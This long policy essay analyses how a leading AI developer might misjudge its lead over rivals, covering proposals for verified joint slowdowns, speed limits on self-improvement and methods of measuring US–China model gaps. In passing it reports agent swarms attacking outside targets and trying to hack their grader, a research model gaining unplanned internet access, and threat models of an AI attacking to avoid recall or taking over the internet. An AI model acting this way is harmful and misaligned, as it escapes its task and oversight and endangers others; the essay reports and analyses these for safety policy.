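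At first, an AI would need people to run the power plants that supply its electricity, so destroying civilisation would be self-defeating. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's post, points out that this protection weakens as automation spreads, because an AI could more easily survive without people and would have more automated systems to attack. In a slow takeoff, more of the economy may be automated before the most capable AI arrives.

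Recalling a system could also provoke it to attack. Sotala suggests that an AI expecting people to destroy it might attack before it was sure it could rebuild afterwards, if waiting seemed worse. A developer therefore needs to act while the system is still too weak to resist. Kokotajlo now focuses less on decisive strategic advantage and more on points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome. Such a point could come well before any company, country or AI dominates the rest.

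Because of these difficulties, a leader that races by mistake may have less chance to correct itself than one that pauses by mistake, even though it keeps more of its lead. The difference is smaller if falling behind leaves someone less careful with the most powerful AI, since the former leader cannot recall that system either. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more defences that work after a system has spread. They call this resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks. Better defences against cyberattacks or epidemics would help whether or not the leader had misjudged its lead.

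### If takeoff speeds up midway

A leader that overestimated its lead has the best chance of correcting the mistake if it notices before its rival catches up, if the rival's advantage does not compound, and if it has kept enough staff and computing power to move faster. A leader that underestimated its lead has to find the flaws in its system while it can still withdraw the system and people can manage without it. In both cases, the leader's chances depend on the pace of takeoff during the correction, which may be much faster than when it made the mistake.

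Even in Christiano's slow takeoff, growth accelerates, with world output doubling over four years before it doubles in one. AI software could accelerate more sharply. RAND cites an estimate that progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and that automating AI research could shorten that doubling time to one or two months.

Suppose a leader begins a six-month correction while its rival's AI is doubling in capability every six months. The leader expects one doubling before the correction takes effect. If the doubling time falls to one month halfway through, the rival's AI goes through half a doubling in the first three months and three doublings in the next three months, becoming about 11 times as capable. The leader might then lose its position because of a delay that seemed acceptable at the start. A leader that had raced by mistake would face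 the same acceleration in its own systems.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much warning people would get. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker AI systems will come before the decisive one, but thinks they may come too late to be useful. For example, a nuclear reactor that could almost sustain a chain reaction came only an hour before the first one that could. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain machinery that humans have, by Yudkowsky's estimate, but far less than 10 percent of the effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can, so AI's usefulness should rise more steadily. That is a good reason to expect valuable systems before superintelligence, but it does not guarantee that each stage will last long enough for a government or company to respond.

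A pause could also cause a jump in capability. If a leader stops training but keeps adding computing power, its next training run may be much larger than its last and skip the intermediate systems that people could have studied. The new data centres that protect it against falling behind would then make its next step more dangerous. It could reduce that danger by training a series of somewhat larger models and testing each one, but only if enough of its lead remained.

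A leader would correct a mistake faster if it had prepared its response in advance. RAND recommends watching for signs that a lead has started to reinforce itself, and being able to act quickly instead of waiting for certainty. A leader could decide beforehand what evidence would make it restart, slow down or withdraw a model, and who has the authority to order each action.

Warning alone may not be enough. Yudkowsky points to Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves. The US drug regulator still kept to its slow pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. If governments responded to AI in the same way, they could see a mistake about the lead years before it became irreversible and still fail to correct it in time.

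## The case for slowing together under verification

A leader that decides alone whether to slow down or race has to rely on its estimate of its lead, and it may learn too late that the estimate was wrong. Supporters of a joint slowdown argue that if the leader and its rivals slow down together, and each can check that the others have done so, nobody needs to know exactly how far ahead anyone is.

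### How a joint slowdown changes the arithmetic

The capability gap is 2^(L/D), where L is the length of the lead and D is the doubling time. A leader that pauses alone reduces L, while a joint slowdown increases D for everyone.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and capability doubles every month. The leader's AI is then eight times as capable as the follower's. If both slow down until capability doubles once a year, the leader's AI is still eight times as capable, but the follower now needs three years to reach that level instead of three months. A later three-month mistake would also change the gap far less than at the old pace.

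All this depends on both sides slowing down. If the follower secretly keeps its old pace, it catches up in a little over three months. The leader therefore still has to judge whether its rival is keeping the agreement, and most proposals include some way to check.

Unlike an equal slowdown, a shared ceiling on capability eliminates the lead, because the leader waits at the ceiling until the follower arrives. The leader can then no longer misjudge its lead, but it has given up its advantage.

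Greenblatt's four plans from 2025 show how much time different degrees of cooperation might provide for safety work.

| Plan | Who holds back | Time for safety work | Three months as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rival countries, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 2.5% |
| B | American companies, with their government's help | 1 to 3 years | 8 to 25% |
| C | The leading company alone | 2 to 9 months | 33 to 150% |
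| D | Nobody, though a few employees work on safety | Little or none | No planned delay to misjudge |

A three-month error hardly matters to a ten-year programme, but a company that is two months ahead and believes it is five months ahead could plan a pause more than twice as long as its lead. Plan A's ten years are also uncertain, because the agreement might not last that long.

### Amodei's three steps

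In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for proposing a slowdown. He thinks AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and they were unrelated to the agents' task. The agents also tried to hack into the system that was grading them.

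The incident did little damage. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its safety commitments.
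- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to working with the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and has begun to do so. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators could tell an American competitor whether Anthropic was slowing down, but they could tell it nothing about a Chinese company that had not let them in.

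Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while the United States keeps its lead, and he hopes to gain a year or two. Whether both are possible depends largely on China. If a follower keeps its pace, the leader can delay its future systems only by the length of its lead before the follower catches up, however gradually the leader slows down. For example, a leader that is eight months ahead and slows to half the follower's pace keeps its lead for 16 months. It makes eight months' progress in that time, so it gains only eight months.

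Even if China would need about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the lower end of Amodei's range would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or the United States held it back. Amodei wants to pursue both. In his second essay, he calls for cooperation with China on safety while keeping chip export controls, and he welcomes a new hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents.

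### A legal speed limit

The second essay, from November 2026, proposes five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

The speed limit is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to improve later ones. It would delay the feedback that makes progress accelerate. In the simple model of accelerating growth, the rate of progress depends on today's capability. With a waiting period of w days, it depends on capability w days ago:

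Rate of change of C today = k × (C, w days ago)^r

Like Ord's minimum time for a round of self-improvement, the wait rules out infinite capability by a fixed date but still allows a fast takeoff.

Lifland estimates that the wait, if it began in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if it stayed in place throughout takeoff, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The company's six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These figures are the middle values of wide ranges.

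The estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic could lengthen its own wait over time.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how to pace AI development. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap would be easier to check, because inspectors can measure computing power, while experts are likely to disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

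### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions and other countries pursue their own interests. In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, describes an agreement that would work even if each side expected the other to cheat.

The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through customer records and by finding large data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. Both new and existing chips go into licensed data centres that both sides can inspect, using monitoring technology that would take another one to two years to develop.

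Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is about as capable as the greatest human experts, and use it under heavy guard to work on alignment. They hand some powers to AI, such as control over nuclear weapons, only once they are very confident that it is aligned, perhaps around 2040.

The agreement also has to cover economic growth, because an economic lead compounds too. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew 150 percent and 100 percent a year respectively, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

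The main danger from cheating comes from the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors might miss. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. That estimate depends on an accurate count of hidden chips. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If the same held for a small secret project, hiding twice as many chips would make it 1.4 times as fast and cut a ten-year margin to about seven years. That is a large error, but it would leave far more time to correct course than misjudging a three-month lead would.

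Plan A also has to finish before the agreement collapses. Alexander points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret projects easier over time, so Alexander thinks the United States and China should complete the plan within a decade or two. If the agreement broke down early, the United States would return to the race without its old lead, because the shared ceiling would have let China catch up.

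### Building the option to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate pause.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes signatories with very different expectations. Anthropic's Drake Thomas thinks there is roughly a 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence. Ball expects a paced AI industry to improve its systems faster than it does today, but without the explosive growth that full automation of research might bring.

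The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter's case. It found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. The letter gives no specific justification for its claims. IFP still recommends preparing now, because waiting for a crisis could lead to hasty measures such as a ban on new data centres.

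IFP proposes conditional pacing. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences for society, or wider use of existing AI.

The think tank lists 23 preparatory measures, including a consortium to develop ways to verify AI agreements, a fully verifiable data centre, and at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to learn more about foreign AI, which would help a leader estimate its lead even if nobody agreed to slow down.

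The US government has so far settled for something much weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

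The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so a company could pass every audit while improving its AI as fast as possible. The auditors report to the company's own board, so a competitor won't necessarily learn from their findings how far behind it is. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

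### What OpenAI's pause cost

Companies can also pause without an agreement. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

A rival that kept going would have become about 2 percent more capable in those 11 days if capability doubled every year, and about 29 percent more capable if it doubled every month. Eleven days is about 18 percent of a two-month lead and 4 percent of a nine-month lead. OpenAI probably lost less ground than this, since the halt covered only its most capable models.

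The same pause could mean giving up far more progress later. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects fully automated research to produce at least one capability jump a day of the size that now takes three to six months. Eleven days would then equal roughly three to five and a half years of progress at the current pace.

Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Parrack suggests that careful development might avoid such setbacks altogether. If a steadier pace prevented even some of them, slowing down would lose a leader less time than the simple arithmetic implies.

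People disagree about whether one company's pause makes a joint slowdown more likely. Hammond thinks American companies are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies this, arguing that the situation is already dangerous enough for a company to stop alone and that its example would make stopping easier for other companies. OpenAI's pause is weak evidence for either view, because it was short and followed a failure in the company's own systems.

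### Who would set the pace

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay within a day of its publication, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Critics of the companies found this agreement suspicious.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a race for customers and investment is dangerous, but objects to letting the company that is winning set the pace for everyone. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

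Smaller companies have a reason to worry about slowing together. If everyone slows from monthly to yearly doubling, a follower that was three months behind will need three years to reach the leader's current level. The leader keeps its advantage for much longer and can earn money from it meanwhile.

Government control of the limits would answer part of this objection. Hammond suggests a narrow antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety, with an independent organisation to verify what companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that Amodei's proposed law would also leave companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they had followed the rules. Neither measure would help a smaller company catch up, but a shared ceiling would, since only the leader would have to wait.

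### Whether China would agree and comply

China has the same reason as a smaller company to distrust an equal slowdown, and Chinese state media have already called the proposals an attempt to contain the country. Amodei's plan calls for China to slow down while the United States continues to restrict its access to chips. Plan A offers China better terms, because a country that is losing the race should welcome an enforced tie, but people who want to preserve the American lead would object to a tie.

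A leader that is unsure of its lead has more reason to accept a tie. Suppose winning is worth 1, a tie is worth 0.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. If racing carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe and slowing together carries a 10 percent risk, the expected value of the tie is 0.45, while that of racing is 0.75 times the leader's chance of winning. The leader should accept the tie unless it is more than 60 percent sure it would win. If the risks are 75 and 40 percent, it should accept even if it is certain it would win, because racing is then worth at most 0.25 and the tie is worth 0.30.

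Those calculations assume that the rival complies. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the blogger josefely (2026) argues that a slowdown by one country alone does not work, and cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Such public support may persuade American politicians to act, but it does not enable them to check what China is doing.

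Inspectors also need to know what counts as a breach. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it, so supporters can promise benefits it may not bring and opponents can attack policies nobody has proposed. Leicht still expects governments to attempt pacing soon, and fears they will choose a badly designed version if a better one is not ready.

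If China refused or cheated, the United States might still be able to slow down. Parrack argues that its most important advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, which matters more than its research lead of a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, enough to make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the American company slowed too much and fell three months behind, it could catch up in a little over three months at that speed.

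A policy that relied on this advantage would depend less on estimating the lead in months, but it would need export controls to keep working. It would also need China not to pool its companies' computing power into a single project that could outpace any individual American company. An American company would have to keep enough computing power available to speed up its research when necessary, and notice in time that it had fallen behind.

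## How accurately a lead can be measured

Anyone who wants to use or protect a lead has to estimate how long it is. As of December 2026, the most recent public comparison puts the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the American frontier, while tests of hacking skill suggest a gap of six or seven months. Different tests of a single Chinese model have produced estimates six months apart, so the error in an estimate can be as large as the lead.

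### Looking up the follower in the leader's past

The simplest way to measure a lead is to find when the leader first reached the follower's latest test score. If a Chinese model in December matches the score the best American model reached in September, China is about three months behind. This method measures the calendar lag, and the AI Futures Project thinks China would need longer than its calendar lag to catch up.

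In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied the method on 3 December, using an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368.

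Kimi's lag was only 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, and 64 days on 4 November, when it published the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A released model's lag grows by a day every day until its developer releases a better one, even though the model itself does not get worse. A leader would therefore have estimated a lag of two months if it checked in early November and three months if it checked in December.

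The leader's progress also comes in jumps. Suppose the best score by a closed model rose from 320 to 340 with a single release. Followers that scored 321 and 340 would both be matched to the date of that release, although their scores are 19 points apart. A follower that scored 320, only one point less than 321, might be matched to a date several months earlier.

### Combining many tests into one score

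A single test can favour one developer, so researchers often combine many. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model's score and counted back to when the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and the longest was the time it took a Chinese model to pass OpenAI's GPT-4.

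The index also reports the uncertainty in each score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little under a month of progress. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, with a confidence interval from 141.0 to 147.2. At that rate, the model could be about three months further behind the best model than its score suggests, or about two months closer.

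The interval for the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, runs from 139.8 to 153.2. A score at the top of that range would have put it ahead of every American model then on sale, and a score at the bottom would have put it about nine months behind. Some of this error may affect all models alike and cancel out in a comparison, but the leader's score also has its own error.

Even when scores are exact, a lead in points can be converted into months in more than one way. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months, so the best closed models had apparently improved faster than that. A follower improving at the long-run rate would therefore need almost seven months to make up the eight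 points, while one matching the leader's recent pace would need four.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between the countries closely resembles the gap between open and closed models. The two gaps will be less alike if Chinese companies stop releasing the weights of their best models.

### Six months apart on one model

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with test results that put it level with American models about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

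CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ:

Chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then puts ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

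V4 Pro's score had a margin of error of 28 points. American models had gained about 460 points in the eight months since GPT-5, so 28 points represents less than a month of progress. Running the same tests more often would make little difference to the estimated lead, but choosing different tests changed it by six months.

Other evaluators tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's general index to date both models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests only hacking, through 70 separate tasks and long attacks on simulated company networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability and hacking.

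| Months behind American models | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | 2 | – |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, general index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, separate hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| CAISI, hacking | – | 4 |
| CAISI, general ability | 8 | 6 |
| UK AISI, attacks on simulated networks | More than 7 | Almost 7 |

On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the leader than V4 Pro was, but a leader that saw only the general index would think V4 Pro had closed the gap and GLM-5.2 had slipped back. The UK institute considers its network attack tests weaker evidence than its separate tasks, because it has fewer of them and cannot always tell why a model got stuck.

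Researchers disagree about whether the gap is growing. On the general index, it shrank from almost 10 months in late 2024 to 2–3.5 months in 2026, and in hacking, from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 months. But *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 tests, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025.

### Why the tests disagree

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, either deliberately or because the questions leak into the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight private tests with nine public ones. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. CAISI found the same pattern with a private test it built, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro scored 44 percent. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's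 newer models at coding, but on CAISI's test it did significantly worse than an older Anthropic model.

Easy tests also hide differences between models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent and V4 Pro scored 97. These scores don't show how much better GPT-5.5 would do on harder problems. Because subjects are weighted equally, a subject in which every model scores near the maximum brings the two models' overall scores closer together.

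Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make a follower look more advanced than its own research would allow. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. The Decoder says the accusation fits Moonshot's uneven results, which were strong on general tests and much weaker in hacking. If that is right, the general score measures how well Moonshot has copied, and the hacking score is a better guide to what it can do alone. The gap could have other causes, such as a decision to train less on hacking.

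The testers' choices also affect the scores. Z.ai supplied a prompt for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. The UK institute did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI switched off some safeguards on American models, which ordinary users cannot do, because a model that refuses to help with hacking would look as if it did not know how. An evaluator without that access might underestimate the leader.

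Private tests are usually the better guide for a government that wants to know whether a follower can do new and difficult work. They are less useful for predicting who will win customers, since a company that mainly wants customer-service software may not care how its supplier's model performs on unfamiliar programming tasks.

### What computing power can reveal

Some analysts measure a lead by comparing chip counts instead of test scores. Chip counts are a better guide to how quickly each side can improve than to where it stands now. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained its November 2025 model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with about a fifth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4 more than two years earlier. The newer model still scored 19 points higher because methods had improved so much.

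The figures for the leaders are also poor. Epoch AI lists the training computation of most leading American models as unknown and marks its number for GPT-5 as speculative. It is more confident about many Chinese models, whose developers publish more details. The public figures are therefore better for the side that is behind, which helps an American leader measure its lead more than it would help a Chinese one.

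An error in counting chips mostly affects forecasts of a lead. Suppose smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres halved the computing advantage that Parrack attributes to a leading American company over its Chinese counterpart. The American company's research would be about 1.3 times as fast as its rival's instead of 1.9 times. Over six months, it would gain two months instead of more than five, if neither copied the other. Even if it had measured its present lead perfectly, it could have planned to use three months of lead that it would never gain.

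### Leads among American companies

The leads between American companies are shorter and harder to measure. At the end of 2025, Google's best model scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's scored 152.0 and Anthropic's scored 149.9. At an improvement rate of 14 points a year, Google was less than two months ahead of OpenAI and three and a half months ahead of Anthropic. But all three confidence intervals included 152, so the models could have been equally good.

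By 23 October 2026 the order had changed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores on Artificial Analysis's general index of 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anthropic led by five points, but nobody has a reliable way to convert that lead into months.

Which model is ahead can also depend on the skill tested. In July, CAISI published results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two hacking tests. Mythos Preview led 57 to 41 in building working attacks from known software flaws. GPT-5.5 scored higher on a broader set of hacking puzzles, 71 to 66, but the difference was within the margin of error. A company can't use public tests to plan a two-month pause if they don't show whether it is ahead.

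### Models that only their developers have seen

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Developers have newer ones, and Raschka notes that they may have reached any given score earlier in private. How much this matters depends on how long each side keeps its models to itself. If both sides improve along the same path and hold back their models for a steady length of time:

True lead = lead in released models + leader's delay − follower's delay

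Suppose a leader is three months ahead in released models and holds each model back for four months before release. Its true lead is six months if its rival holds models back for one month, but only one month if the rival holds them back for six. The leader knows its own delay but has to guess its rival's.

A leader is particularly likely to overestimate its lead if it compares its own unreleased model with its rival's released one. In this example, that comparison would give a lead of seven months, which is right only if the rival has no newer model.

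Such delays can last months. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Rivals at least knew during that time that the model existed. They would have had much less evidence of OpenAI's progress if it had not announced the model.

Outsiders learn something about private models when a company lets evaluators in. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that proves how far ahead it is may therefore help its rivals catch up.

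The evidence METR could see did not settle the matter either, since much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. A rival with no access is unlikely to produce a more precise estimate.

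Inside information also goes out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. If capability doubled every month, Anthropic's AI would have become about 13 times as capable in that time.

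Even public models are becoming harder to assess. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page on how long a task each model can complete, covers only public models and sometimes skips a release or lists it late. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Those abilities would decide how fast a takeoff goes.

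### Releases that changed the estimates

In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 was almost ten months behind on the general index. Less than four weeks later, the company released R1, which Raschka places 130 days behind OpenAI's first reasoning models. The two figures come from different indices, but anyone relying on the first had to cut the estimated lead by more than half within a month.

People who concluded in January 2025 that China was only four months behind had previously overestimated the American lead, but they were now probably underestimating it. When R1 appeared, OpenAI had already announced o3, which was much better. By December 2025, a year after that announcement, Epoch AI had still found no Chinese model that surpassed o3. OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, so the announced version might have been easier to match than the released one.

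Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a bigger shock on 16 July 2026. American officials and companies had taken comfort from estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of building web pages. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks".

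Later tests supported neither the old estimate nor the headline. In Moonshot's own published results, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 tests, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 fell well short of the newest American models at hacking. Raschka estimates that K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) described Chinese models as potentially three to six months behind, about half the estimate that officials had relied on before K3.

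The pattern repeated with K3.1 Pro. On 23 October it scored 55 on the general index, three points behind the best American model and ahead of OpenAI's and Google's models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that six weeks later it trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points. Newer American models probably explain most of the change, although Artificial Analysis also sometimes changes the tests in that index. A follower looks closest on the day it releases a model, which is also when it gets the most attention from the press and politicians. A leader that reacts to the headlines will therefore tend to underestimate its lead.

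Specialised tests have consistently shown longer leads than general ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months in hacking (October 2026). A country worried about cyberattacks might reasonably plan around the hacking figure, but a company competing to sell general-purpose AI would be safer assuming a lead of three months.

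### The Soviet bomb and the missile gap

Governments made much larger mistakes about their leads during the Cold War. In July 1948 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949, ten months before that earliest date. The United States had expected its monopoly to last about five more years, but it lasted 14 more months. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

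A decade later, American intelligence made the opposite mistake. A national estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Many politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, although the United States was ahead. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviets actually had about four in service, and the United States had dozens.

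The two cases show that a well-funded intelligence service can misjudge the same rival in either direction by most of the length of a lead. A stated range may also be too narrow, as it was when the bomb arrived before the earliest estimated date. The cases don't show how often such estimates fail, because people remember these two for how badly they failed.

AI companies also reveal far more than the Soviet weapons programme did. Moonshot publishes its models, so anyone with enough computers can test them, and an error of four years about a released model is hardly conceivable. The Soviet comparison fits secret models much better, and it also fits estimates based on computing power. The 1958 figure described how many missiles the Soviets could build if they tried, but they chose to build far fewer of that generation. A count of a rival's chips likewise indicates what the rival could train,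 which may be quite different from what it is training.

### How much capability the errors represent

A faster takeoff affects these errors differently. An inaccurate test leads to an error in estimated capability, which then causes an error in months. If a test underestimates the follower's capability by half a doubling, the leader overestimates its lead by six months when capability doubles every 12 months, but by only two weeks when it doubles every month. In both cases, the leader misjudges the capability gap by a factor of 1.41.

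Errors caused by delay, by contrast, grow as progress speeds up. If a rival keeps a new model secret for four months, it hides a third of a doubling when capability doubles every year and four doublings when capability doubles every month. The claim that faster progress makes misjudging a lead more damaging is therefore strongest when the mistake comes from secrecy, late reports or old estimates. It applies to mistakes from bad tests only if the tests get worse as AI improves, which METR's difficulties suggest may already be happening.

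The table converts each error into a ratio with the capability-gap formula. It assumes that the error in months stays the same, so the last column is probably too high for the rows that rely on test scores. The six-month error is the full disagreement over V4 Pro. The three-month errors are roughly the size of evaluators' disagreement about GLM-5.2 and of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's score for a single model. The four-month error is the delay between o3's announcement and its release.

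| Lead | Estimate | Plausible error | Gap from the error, doubling every 12 months | Gap from the error, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States over China, general tests, December 2026 | About 3 months | 3 months | 1.19 | 8 |
| United States over China, tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2 to 8 months | 6 months | 1.41 | 64 |
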